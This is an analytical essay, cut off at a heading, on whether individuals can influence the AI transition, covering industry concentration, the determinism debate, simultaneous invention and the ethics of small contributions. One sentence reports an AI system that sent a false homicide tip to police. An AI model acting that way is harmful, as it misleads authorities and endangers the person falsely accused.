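# Whether individuals can influence the AI transition, and the case for building institutions and projects

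## What the question is and who makes the decisions about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems able to do things that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. Many people who follow the field expect an AI transition, a period in which these systems take over much of the work, research and decision-making that people do now. Some look forward to it and others expect a catastrophe. Many in both groups believe they personally have no say in how it goes.

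People make every decision about AI, and often very few people are involved. Only a few firms, the frontier AI companies, train the most capable models. They compete with each other for customers and investment, their governments compete for military and economic advantage, and each can point to the others as a reason to keep going. A nurse in Leeds or a programmer in Nairobi appears to have no part in these decisions, so the belief that individuals can't influence the AI transition has an obvious basis. The open question is whether anyone outside the small group making these decisions can influence the outcome, and how they could best use that influence.

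### Two claims

People who argue about whether individuals can influence the AI transition tend to conflate two claims. The agency claim is that individuals and small groups can alter the course of AI. The building claim is that founding institutions and projects is a better response to powerlessness than resignation. A project here means a bounded effort by a person or small group with a stated aim. An institution is an organisation or set of rules that continues to shape behaviour after its founders leave.

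Either claim could be true without the other. If influence sits almost entirely with people who hold senior posts in a company or a ministry, the agency claim is true, but a newcomer would do better to get a job there, or to lobby someone who has one, than to start another organisation that competes for the same staff and donors. If nobody can change where AI is going, a town might still set up a retraining scheme or a fund for people who lose their jobs, and everyone involved might be much better off than if they had given up. The building claim would then be true, but only if "better" means better for the people who live through the transition rather than for the course of AI. Building may also be better than resignation but worse than voting, protesting or joining an existing organisation.

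The agency claim needs a measure of influence, because everyone changes the world in some trivial way. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens and what would have happened had the person or group not acted. Suppose an engineer invents a training method that a rival would have found eight months later. The engineer's counterfactual influence is the effect of having the method eight months earlier, plus whatever follows from one firm having it before another. This is much less than the full effect of the method. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing, is high in this case. An act is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. Influence can also do harm, even when the intent is good. Someone who founds a careful AI company to make the field safer may mostly add a competitor to the race. The version of the agency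 claim worth arguing over therefore requires that people can make a difference large enough, and predictable enough in its direction, to justify the effort.

### Five things a person might change

"The course of AI" covers at least five separate questions: whether a technology arrives, when, in what form, under whose control and with what safeguards. Some are much harder to influence than others.

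Preventing a technology from ever arriving requires stopping every capable developer everywhere, indefinitely. It is much easier to change when the technology arrives, since one decision at one leading company can shift the date. A few extra months may be worth having if somebody uses them to prepare.

Form covers choices such as whether a company sells access to a model on its own servers or publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. There is evidence that these choices have shifted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an interface to their own servers and withheld the training code for 80. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had withheld code. So the technology does not determine the form. Commercial pressure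 may still determine it, and the shift towards secrecy is not evidence that any individual directed it.

Control covers who owns the systems, who can give them orders and who collects the proceeds. Safeguards include testing before release, security against theft, and someone's power to call a halt. Control and safeguards can conflict. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up some control over the model and also lets outsiders remove its safeguards. A person who thinks very capable AI is inevitable can consistently believe that people can do a lot to influence its safeguards.

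### Who decides now

Companies made 87 of the 95 models on Stanford HAI's list, or 91.6%. Universities working alone made one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese firm Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. The list is hand-picked, and the number of releases is a poor measure of a company's influence. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had only seven entries, yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, judged in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together seem to make up most of the frontier AI market.

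Money explains much of this. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power ("compute") and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. It also estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain. Their total is a little over a third of Stanford HAI's worldwide figure of 17.1 million, so most AI compute was still outside the frontier companies, though Epoch AI thinks their share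 may grow substantially within a few years.

The best-known AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of the computers they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The supply chain behind those computers is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of all AI compute, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) lead in making the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

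The number of people involved is also small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees across all jobs at the end of September 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says "a few thousand technical experts" have the know-how to pursue superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That would be fewer than one person in a million. Companies repeatedly bid for what Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes as "the same small circle of people". Even fewer people work on making the systems safe. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed from a rough estimate of company staffing that they might fit on one transatlantic flight.

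Within the companies, fewer people than that hold formal authority. Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to work for the benefit of humanity, which raises the question of who could hold them to it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its public share offering, seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The trust is a limited check because the founders and employees acting together can overrule it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

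At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the company, and its safety committee has the explicit power to halt the release of a model. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Formal authority can also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

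Governments could override any of these arrangements, but in the United States they have so far mostly declined to. On 29 September 2026 seven people, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a committee of each board read the results. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the accord provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties, and that governments of the Global South could only watch. An administration can still drop a hands-off policy. Within weeks, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia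 police, the White House announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) recount in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*.

Some forecasters therefore worry more about heads of government than about chief executives. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader account for only about 8 of those 23 points, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. nonplus acknowledges that the figures are largely gut estimates, but the reason for the low company share is sound, because a state has the means to stop a firm on its own territory.

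### Why concentration cuts both ways

This excludes most people from decisions about AI. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, distinguishes freedom from influence. Someone who can choose freely among the options on a screen may have had no part in deciding which options appear there. By that standard, more than a billion people can use AI every day without having any influence over it.

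But concentration also means that fewer companies need to be influenced. Suppose a safeguard works only if every developer adopts it, and each is 80% likely to do so, independently of the rest. With six developers, the chance that all of them adopt it is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. With sixty, it is roughly one in 650,000. Real companies watch and copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but universal adoption is still more likely with fewer developers. The physical supply chain is also concentrated, and a determined government would know where to find the chip factories and data centres.

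Two things limit this advantage. Investors, generals and lobbyists can identify the same points of influence and push on them too, usually with better access. The concentration also weakens over time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with published weights, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was as good at hacking as the closed models had been six or seven months earlier. A campaigner who persuades every leading American firm to withhold a dangerous skill may therefore delay its spread by about half a year rather than prevent it, though that delay may be valuable.

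### Four positions from which people act

Employees of frontier AI companies are closest to the decisions about AI's form, timing and safeguards, and those with scarce skills have bargaining power. OpenAI's staff showed this power when they revolted in 2023, though they used it to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee their chief executive.

A person can also start a new organisation. Competing at the frontier is out of reach for nearly everyone, because even famous researchers who leave to found their own firms need billions, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). Anthropic began as a breakaway after a disagreement over safety, but the sums needed then were far smaller. A new body that tests, audits, advises or campaigns needs much less money, and some can find customers among the signatories of the White House accord, each of which has promised to hire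 an independent auditor.

Members of a profession have little part in making AI models, but they have a say in how the models are used. Daly gives the example of a teacher deciding whether a tool belongs in the classroom. Doctors, judges and auditors make similar choices, and a professional body can turn thousands of these choices into a rule.

People can also act as citizens, by voting, writing to representatives, joining campaigns and attending planning meetings. Local opposition to data centres in the United States has come from both parties, and a data centre is one of the few parts of the AI industry that needs a particular town's consent. Many people hold more than one of these roles, and the ways to exert influence differ enough between them that an argument for hope or despair about one may not apply to the others.

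How much a person can influence the AI transition from any given position is a factual question, and each kind of evidence about it has different strengths and limits. Theoretical arguments can establish what follows from their premises, but estimating the size of an effect requires numbers, which are usually guesses. Historical studies cover events whose outcomes are known. However, each event happened only once, historians seldom write about forgotten campaigners, and AI may differ from earlier technologies in the respect that matters. The record of the AI field itself doesn't depend on analogy, but it is short, and much of it comes from participants with reputations and shares at stake. Its outcomes are also still unknown, including whether OpenAI's safety committee will be decisive or have little effect.

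Surveys can measure how much influence people believe they have, which may be very different from how much they actually have. Randomised experiments come closest to showing what would have happened if nobody had acted, because they include a control group for comparison. But researchers can randomise only small actions, such as sending a letter to a legislator or offering a training course, not the founding of a company like OpenAI.

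## The argument that the course of AI is already fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive in a largely fixed order whatever people choose. If it is true of AI, then a safety researcher, a minister and a chief executive have little more influence over its course than the nurse in Leeds, and most of the agency claim fails.

Scholars sometimes use "determinism" to mean something other than the claim that AI's course is fixed. In *Acting Upon Us*, Tudge and Schmitt (2026) define it as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and they consider the question settled because researchers who study the social side of science and technology have conclusively rejected that idea. A person could agree with those researchers and still think AI will arrive at much the same date whoever builds it.

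The boldest recent case for a fixed course comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water reaches the bottom anyway. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and nobody chose those dependencies. Telescopes had to wait for ground lenses.
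2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies that have never met end up with the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
4. When a technology offers large, quick advantages and has no good substitute, attempts to do without it fail.
5. AI that replaces workers completely is a technology of this kind, and in the long run AI that merely assists workers can't compete with it.
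6. So somebody will build AI that automates all work, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it.

They add that full automation would be very good for people, bringing material abundance and new medical cures, and that hastening it is therefore the right choice. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

### Two awkward cases and a narrower claim

Nuclear power and human cloning seem to contradict this argument, because the United States nearly stopped building reactors and no country has taken up cloning. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and dams also produce energy at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since they have no substitute and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

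They concede that cloning looks like a counterexample. But they argue that it would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone much of an advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since it became feasible. They therefore think it is too early to conclude that people can resist a technology with immediate rewards.

These answers narrow the claim considerably. The essay opens with the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, regardless of what anyone chooses. After the discussion of nuclear power and cloning, the claim covers only technologies that have overwhelming, quick advantages and no substitute, and Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay or regulate even those. Even if nobody can determine whether such a technology arrives, people might still influence when it arrives, what form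 it takes, who controls it and what safeguards it has.

The most detailed reply came three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), which rejects total determinism. The title compares that view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier inventions, but argues that people with the same knowledge can still choose what to work on first. For example, building a bigger shield doesn't require bigger arrows, and software for defending computers doesn't have to come after software for attacking them.

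### What simultaneous invention shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to make aluminium, by dissolving its oxide in a molten mineral and passing a current through the solution. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly identical telephone designs at the US patent office. If any one of these six people had chosen another career, the aluminium process, the jet engine and the telephone would still have arrived at about the same time.

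A list of famous cases doesn't show how common multiple invention is. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter checked about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia list, and found independent efforts at 105 of them (55%). These efforts include workable ideas that were only described, such as the kind of transistor Julius Lilienfeld patented in 1926. Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built it with the materials of the time, and Bell Labs didn't seek its own patent until 1948. At least two efforts succeeded or came close for 72 of the inventions (38%).

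That 38% probably understates how often a replacement was available, since people tend to stop working on a problem when somebody else solves it. Copying, however, inflates the figure. Thomas Hancock, for example, began working on vulcanised rubber only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Potter tried to exclude such cases but acknowledges that some may remain.

The rates are far lower for ordinary discoveries. Matt Clancy reviews the research in New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, deposit almost all their models in a shared database before publication, so we can see when two teams have solved the same problem. This happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of scientists suggests a similar rate of about 2.5% per project.

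Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long an idea might stay missing if its discoverer dropped it. If the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2% to 3% a year, the idea has a 54% to 67% chance of still being missing after 20 years. Clancy also tries 10%, because important problems attract more people, and the chance falls to 12%.

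The same formula gives an estimate of delay. At 10% a year, a replacement becomes more likely than not after between six and seven years. An idea can be very likely to turn up eventually and still arrive most of a decade late because one person gave up on it. The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, though it may well rise as more people enter a field. Still, it shows that "somebody would have done it" does not imply "somebody would have done it just as soon", and only the most dramatic cases, like the telephone, support both claims.

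The yearly chance is probably well above 10% at the frontier of AI, where well-funded companies pursue the same obvious goals. It is probably much lower for an unfashionable idea about how to test or secure a model. Clancy considers discoveries most fragile when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

Any pair of simultaneous inventors is also limited as evidence. Hall and Héroult drew on the same chemistry and on electrical equipment that earlier engineers had developed. From their case, we can infer what happens if you remove one inventor and leave everything else in place, but not what happens if you change the science, the funding or the demand.

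Wars have created conditions close to that experiment. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. The share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85%, and, judging by the titles of new papers, the two groups' subjects grew further apart each year. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years before learning that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. If technical knowledge followed a single fixed sequence, the separated groups should have continued to pursue the same research.

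Prerequisites can also go unused for a long time. The science and technology behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, as Potter notes in an essay that (Roughly) Daily excerpts. Jason Crawford points out in Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* that an invention needs a market as well as technical possibility. Laws, taxes and subsidies affect whether that market exists.

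Barnett and colleagues offer GPT-4 as a case in which invention did quickly follow its prerequisites. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. However, Nvidia's revenue depends on what its customers choose to buy, so if fewer people had bet on AI, that computing power would have become available later. Drago makes a similar point about the decisions to found OpenAI with donated money and to release ChatGPT, either of which could have gone the other way.

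Simultaneous invention is good evidence that inventors of important things are replaceable. It is weak evidence that the timing of inventions is fixed, because the shared conditions that make inventors replaceable can arise early or late. It is also weak evidence that the outcome is fixed, because a list of inventions leaves out anything that could have been invented but wasn't.

### Civilisations that never met

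When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been out of contact with Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet Barnett and colleagues list many things the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common, including irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, monumental stone buildings, tax officials and standing armies. At this level of description the resemblance is remarkable, and it does suggest that some solutions are much easier to reach than others.

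But the Spanish also had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. Even if both societies were on the same path, the Spanish were much further along it, which helped them conquer the Aztecs. Similarly, an AI transition could have a fixed destination and still happen centuries earlier or later.

Drago's favourite counterexample is the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures that may have been toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than 60 miles long, but nobody there used carts. The usual explanation is that the region had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas in South America had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. A determinist could answer that carts offered little advantage in those conditions. Even if that is true, the example shows that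 an invention can be known but go unused for centuries, contrary to the claim that technologies appear almost as soon as they become possible.

Printing shows that an invention's effects can depend on where it appears. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it costly to use, and it had far less effect there than in Europe. The effects differed whether one takes this history as evidence of divergence or as evidence that useful ideas eventually recur.

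A broader argument for contingency starts from the fact that influence is very unequal. A few people at a few moments may affect the future more than millions of others do. One example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. If many such moments lie ahead, small differences could compound until possible futures have little in common. But differences can also cancel out. When one company drops a profitable product, its rivals have a reason to pick it up, so competition can lead to the same result. Petrov's decision affected whether there would be a war, but it doesn't show that someone else could have prevented missiles from being built.

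A better response from determinists to the old cases is that ancient societies didn't face modern competition. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technical change was less predictable before capitalism because no economic "force field" guided it. Matthijs Maas quotes this argument in *No True Scotland* and warns that dismissing each divergent society as insufficiently technological can make determinism impossible to refute. Maas would admit evidence from a wide range of societies and then debate how much weight it deserves. That seems right, and it applies to both sides. Barnett and colleagues can't count the Aztecs as evidence only when they resemble the Spanish. Heilbroner's point is still a good reason to give more weight to recent cases, in which states and firms had strong incentives to adopt whatever worked.

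### Can people refuse a useful technology?

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of restrictions that failed. Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printing, and Protestantism spread anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Both efforts failed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

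These examples show that restrictions can fail, but three failures chosen to illustrate a thesis don't show how often restrictions fail. Large rewards also don't always defeat controls quickly. China kept the secret of silk production from spreading west for centuries, even though anyone who copied it could have made a fortune. The case is a poor model for AI, because China was guarding a technology it used itself at a time when information moved slowly.

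Like encryption software, a model's weights cost almost nothing to copy once a company has published them. But training a new frontier model depends on chip factories and data centres that a government can find, while officials trying to control encryption programs had no such equipment to look for.

The history of nuclear weapons also supports determinism less than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Several countries built them, as the argument predicts, but stockpiles have fallen far below their Cold War peak and nobody has used one in war since 1945. People failed to prevent the technology, yet they still had considerable influence over how many weapons exist and how they are used.

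If a government had begun cloning its best scientists a generation ago, the oldest clones would be starting their careers about now. No government is known to have tried. The reasons may include disgust and doubts about the benefits as well as law, so Barnett and colleagues are right that the case can't prove people would hold back from something more lucrative. But they treat a pause of one generation as almost no evidence of control, and for anyone worried about AI, a pause that long would be an extraordinary success.

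Their argument also assumes that people's ability to coordinate is fixed, but that ability can grow. In 1945 no international agency inspected nuclear facilities, and by the end of the 1950s there was one. If people became better at making agreements and checking that others were keeping them, they could turn down technologies that they could not have turned down before. But such institutions usually take decades to mature, and AI may develop too quickly for that. In *AI is already here*, Pinero De Plaza (2026) asks whether the existing means of collective influence can work at the speed of innovation, and cites research on 130 technologies in which the newer ones generally spread faster.

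The intensity of competition between states varies too. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition is more intense. This supports the mechanism behind the Mechanize argument, but it also implies that the pace of adoption depends partly on how threatened governments feel, which diplomats can sometimes change.

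### Building a substitute

If people can give up a technology when they have a good substitute, one way to gain control over a dangerous technology is to build the substitute. Drago's main example is renewable energy. For a long time wind and solar power couldn't compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised them, investors funded them, and engineers improved them until they could compete on price in many places. Manufacturers also learned to make equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, so the early subsidies helped remove the need for later ones.

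This is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones. It is Drago's strongest point because it uses Barnett and colleagues' nuclear power example against them. They argue that people had a choice about nuclear power because substitutes existed, and they take those substitutes as given. But people who wanted that choice spent decades developing renewable energy as a substitute.

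The energy transition is an imperfect guide to AI. Households don't care how their electricity is made, so solar power can replace coal without customers giving anything up. But an employer who wants to stop paying wages may not accept a tool that makes employees more productive as a substitute for a machine that replaces them. The energy transition also took decades, and it depended much more on government subsidies than on any one inventor. It shows that people acting together can redirect a technology, but not that a particular person can.

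Drago also argues that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people gave up lacked decisive advantages and that any technology people adopted was unavoidable. The charge is fair as the essay stands, since it never explains how to measure a decisive advantage before seeing what people do. The narrower claim could still be tested by collecting technologies that generals or investors rated as highly valuable at the time and counting how many their countries gave up. A long list would count heavily against the claim, and a short one would support it.

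### Will full automation win?

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation would beat assistance, using cleaning as an example. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, while a thousand robots that can do the whole job could clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there. They think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

Drago answers that tools which help people could improve faster, because they have more potential customers and individuals tend to try new products sooner than large organisations do. Part of this case relied on the poor performance of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in 2025. That part is now weak, because by late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In many other jobs, it remains unclear whether a person with AI will keep an advantage over AI alone, particularly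 where customers want to deal with a human. Still, Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument on the economics of automation.

They haven't shown that the advantage must determine the outcome everywhere. Employers have to follow rules about liability, licensing and safety when they automate. A hospital that could run without doctors may not be legally allowed to, and a government could keep that restriction in place for years, though patients would get somewhat worse care if the machines were better.

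Both sides have money at stake. Mechanize's founders profit if companies automate faster, and they need engineers who are willing to help. Drago recommends several alternatives to full automation, including AI models that serve individual users, and co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing such models. These interests are a reason to check both sides' examples, though they don't make either argument wrong.

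Drago finds it suspicious that people who believe a future is inevitable work so hard to bring it about. This isn't suspicious in this case, because a person can consistently believe that full automation is certain and that it would be better to have it in 2035 than in 2045. But recruiting people to bring it forward makes sense only if they can affect the date, so anyone who accepts the job offer for that reason also accepts a version of the claim that individuals can influence the AI transition.

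Belief in inevitability can also directly speed up AI development. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, observe that the belief that AI will transform society creates competitive pressure to develop it first. If two companies each expect the other to build a system regardless, neither has much reason to wait, and both may build it sooner than if they had thought restraint was possible.

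### What a delay of five years would be worth

Suppose Barnett and colleagues are right that full automation is coming, and people could postpone it by only five years. The value of the delay would depend on how much else was fixed. If full automation were certain to kill everyone, the delay would give everyone five more years of life. If it were certain to go well, some people would die during the delay from diseases that AI could have helped to cure. In the most important case, automation is certain but its outcome is not, and people might use the extra time to make a good outcome more likely.

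About 60 million people die each year. If full automation would immediately start preventing a third of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to roughly 100 million deaths that automation would have prevented. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by 1.25 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the medical benefits were smaller or slower to arrive. However, the delay would save lives only if people used the five years to make AI safer.

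These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why people who agree that full automation is inevitable can still disagree about whether to delay it. Those who think another five years of safety research would achieve almost nothing should oppose a delay, while those who think the research could reduce the risk by several percentage points should want one.

Time could matter for incomes as well. Drago notes that Barnett, earlier in 2025, estimated a one-in-three chance that AI would push wages below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. Mechanize's founders expect investments, welfare payments and charity to support people instead. If they are right, it would be sensible to have those arrangements in place before wages fall that far, which could take time because legislatures are slow.

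*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, illustrates this with the end of the British Empire. Britain was always going to lose most of its colonies, yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. The essay acknowledges that going slowly can also do harm. For instance, opponents of self-driving cars may delay a technology that would save many lives. But it argues that anyone who speeds up the AI transition is responsible for leaving society less time to prepare, and can't use inevitability as an excuse.

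Ownership is similarly undecided. The same automated factory could enrich a few shareholders, pay a dividend to every citizen or let its former workers retire early, depending on who owns it and how the government taxes it. A person could accept nearly all of the Mechanize argument about production and still think that the struggle over who benefits has barely begun. Owners have an advantage because they can use their wealth from automation to buy political influence, but the history of simultaneous invention does not determine who will win.

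There is strong evidence that important inventions rarely depend on one inventor, so a researcher who refuses to work on an obvious improvement to AI will probably not prevent it. There is much weaker evidence that the date of an invention is fixed, and weaker evidence still that its safeguards and ownership are.

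## How to estimate the difference one person makes

Thousands of people acting together might change the safeguards on AI even if none of them could do so alone. One more letter to a legislator, or one more safety researcher, may seem to change nothing. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an act is worth doing if it will almost certainly make no difference. They usually use examples such as voting and buying meat.

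### Why equal shares give the wrong answer

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) lists five mistakes people make when they work out how much good an act does. One is to give each member of a group an equal share of the credit.

Suppose floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are already on their way, and you could be the fifth. If you go and the five of you split the credit equally, you would be credited with saving 20 lives. But the miners would survive without you, and in the same time you could, on your own, save ten other people who will die if you go to the mine.

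Now suppose that only three others can come. If you go elsewhere to save 50 people, the lift stays down and all hundred miners die. Yet going elsewhere would seem better if you divided the credit equally, because your share for saving the miners would be only 25 lives.

Parfit in effect proposes measuring each person's counterfactual influence instead. When five people come to the mine, each has none. When exactly four come, each has an influence of a hundred lives. Those four figures add up to 400, which is more than the number of miners, but this is not an error, because each figure is the number of lives that would be lost if one particular person stayed away.

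This measure also accounts for replaceability. Suppose you can save one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that someone else will save the life if you don't. Parfit concludes that you should save the arm. Similarly, someone considering a job at an AI safety organisation should compare themselves with the runner-up rather than with an unfilled job. But if the runner-up then takes another useful job, and the person they displace does the same, the field may still gain nearly one extra worker.

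Counterfactual influence is a poor guide to blame. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither changes the outcome, but both have clearly done wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. So two AI companies that release equally dangerous models can't escape blame by pointing to each other, even if each is right that the danger would have existed anyway.

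### Small chances of large effects

Another mistake Parfit identifies is treating a very small chance as no chance. A nuclear engineer might reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person, but not a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people. And if a reactor has many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, engineers who ignore all of those chances will have a catastrophe fairly soon.

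*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) applies this reasoning to buying chicken. Suppose a butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases then make no difference to the farm, but a customer who doesn't know how many other people are buying has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. This is true for any crate size, because a customer has a 1 in *T* chance of triggering an order for *T* chickens.

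The butcher's order depends on the day's total, not on any customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. Kagan accepts that someone who knows that exactly 66 others will buy can be sure of making no difference. The argument therefore works only for people who don't know how close they are to a threshold.

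A letter to a legislator can work the same way. Suppose a legislator will back a bill on AI testing after receiving a certain number of letters, and you consider every number from 1 to 1,000 equally likely. If *n* other people write, your letter changes the outcome only if the number needed is exactly *n* + 1. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000 for any *n* below 1,000. If the legislator's support would be worth £5 million to the public, your letter is worth £5,000 on average, which is a very good return on half an hour's work.

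### What slack does to the estimate

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that people usually know too much for this argument to work. Budolfson gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, so one sale could trigger 5,000 extra shirts. For a purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is close to zero.

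Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar slack. For example, wholesalers can sell old meat to dog-food makers, so one customer's choice may never affect a farm. The chance of being pivotal depends much more on how far the usual level of activity is from the nearest threshold than on how many people are involved.

Legislators' offices may have slack too. Suppose staff treat the first 500 letters as routine, and the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 501 to 1,000. If you have no idea how many others will write, and consider every number from 0 to 999 equally likely, there is a 50% chance that at least 500 of them do. If they do, your letter has a 1 in 500 chance of being pivotal. The overall chance is still 1 in 1,000, so the slack makes no difference.

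But suppose you know that bills like this usually attract about 200 letters, and you think there is only a 1% chance that between 500 and 999 others will write. Your chance of being pivotal is then 1% of 1 in 500, or 1 in 50,000, and the value of your letter falls from £5,000 to £100. If the chance that so many others will write is only one in a million, your letter is worth about a penny.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies to Budolfson that slack moves thresholds but doesn't remove them. Slack makes the expected effect of one person's action negligible only for someone with detailed evidence about where the thresholds are and how many others will act, and Hedden doubts that most people have such evidence. Effects can also take years to appear. Budolfson points out that a slightly lower beef price has little effect on how many cattle a rancher raises this year, but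 Hedden answers that lower profits may lead some ranchers to leave the business later.

Each of them is right about some people. A first-time letter-writer may know nothing about a legislator's mail, while a lobbyist may know enough about it to see that one more letter would be useless. But the lobbyist can use that knowledge to recruit others. If 200 people would write anyway, recruiting another 400 brings the total to 600, which gives the campaign a 20% chance of reaching the threshold. Slack therefore weakens the case for acting alone much more than the case for organising.

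### Elections as the best-measured case

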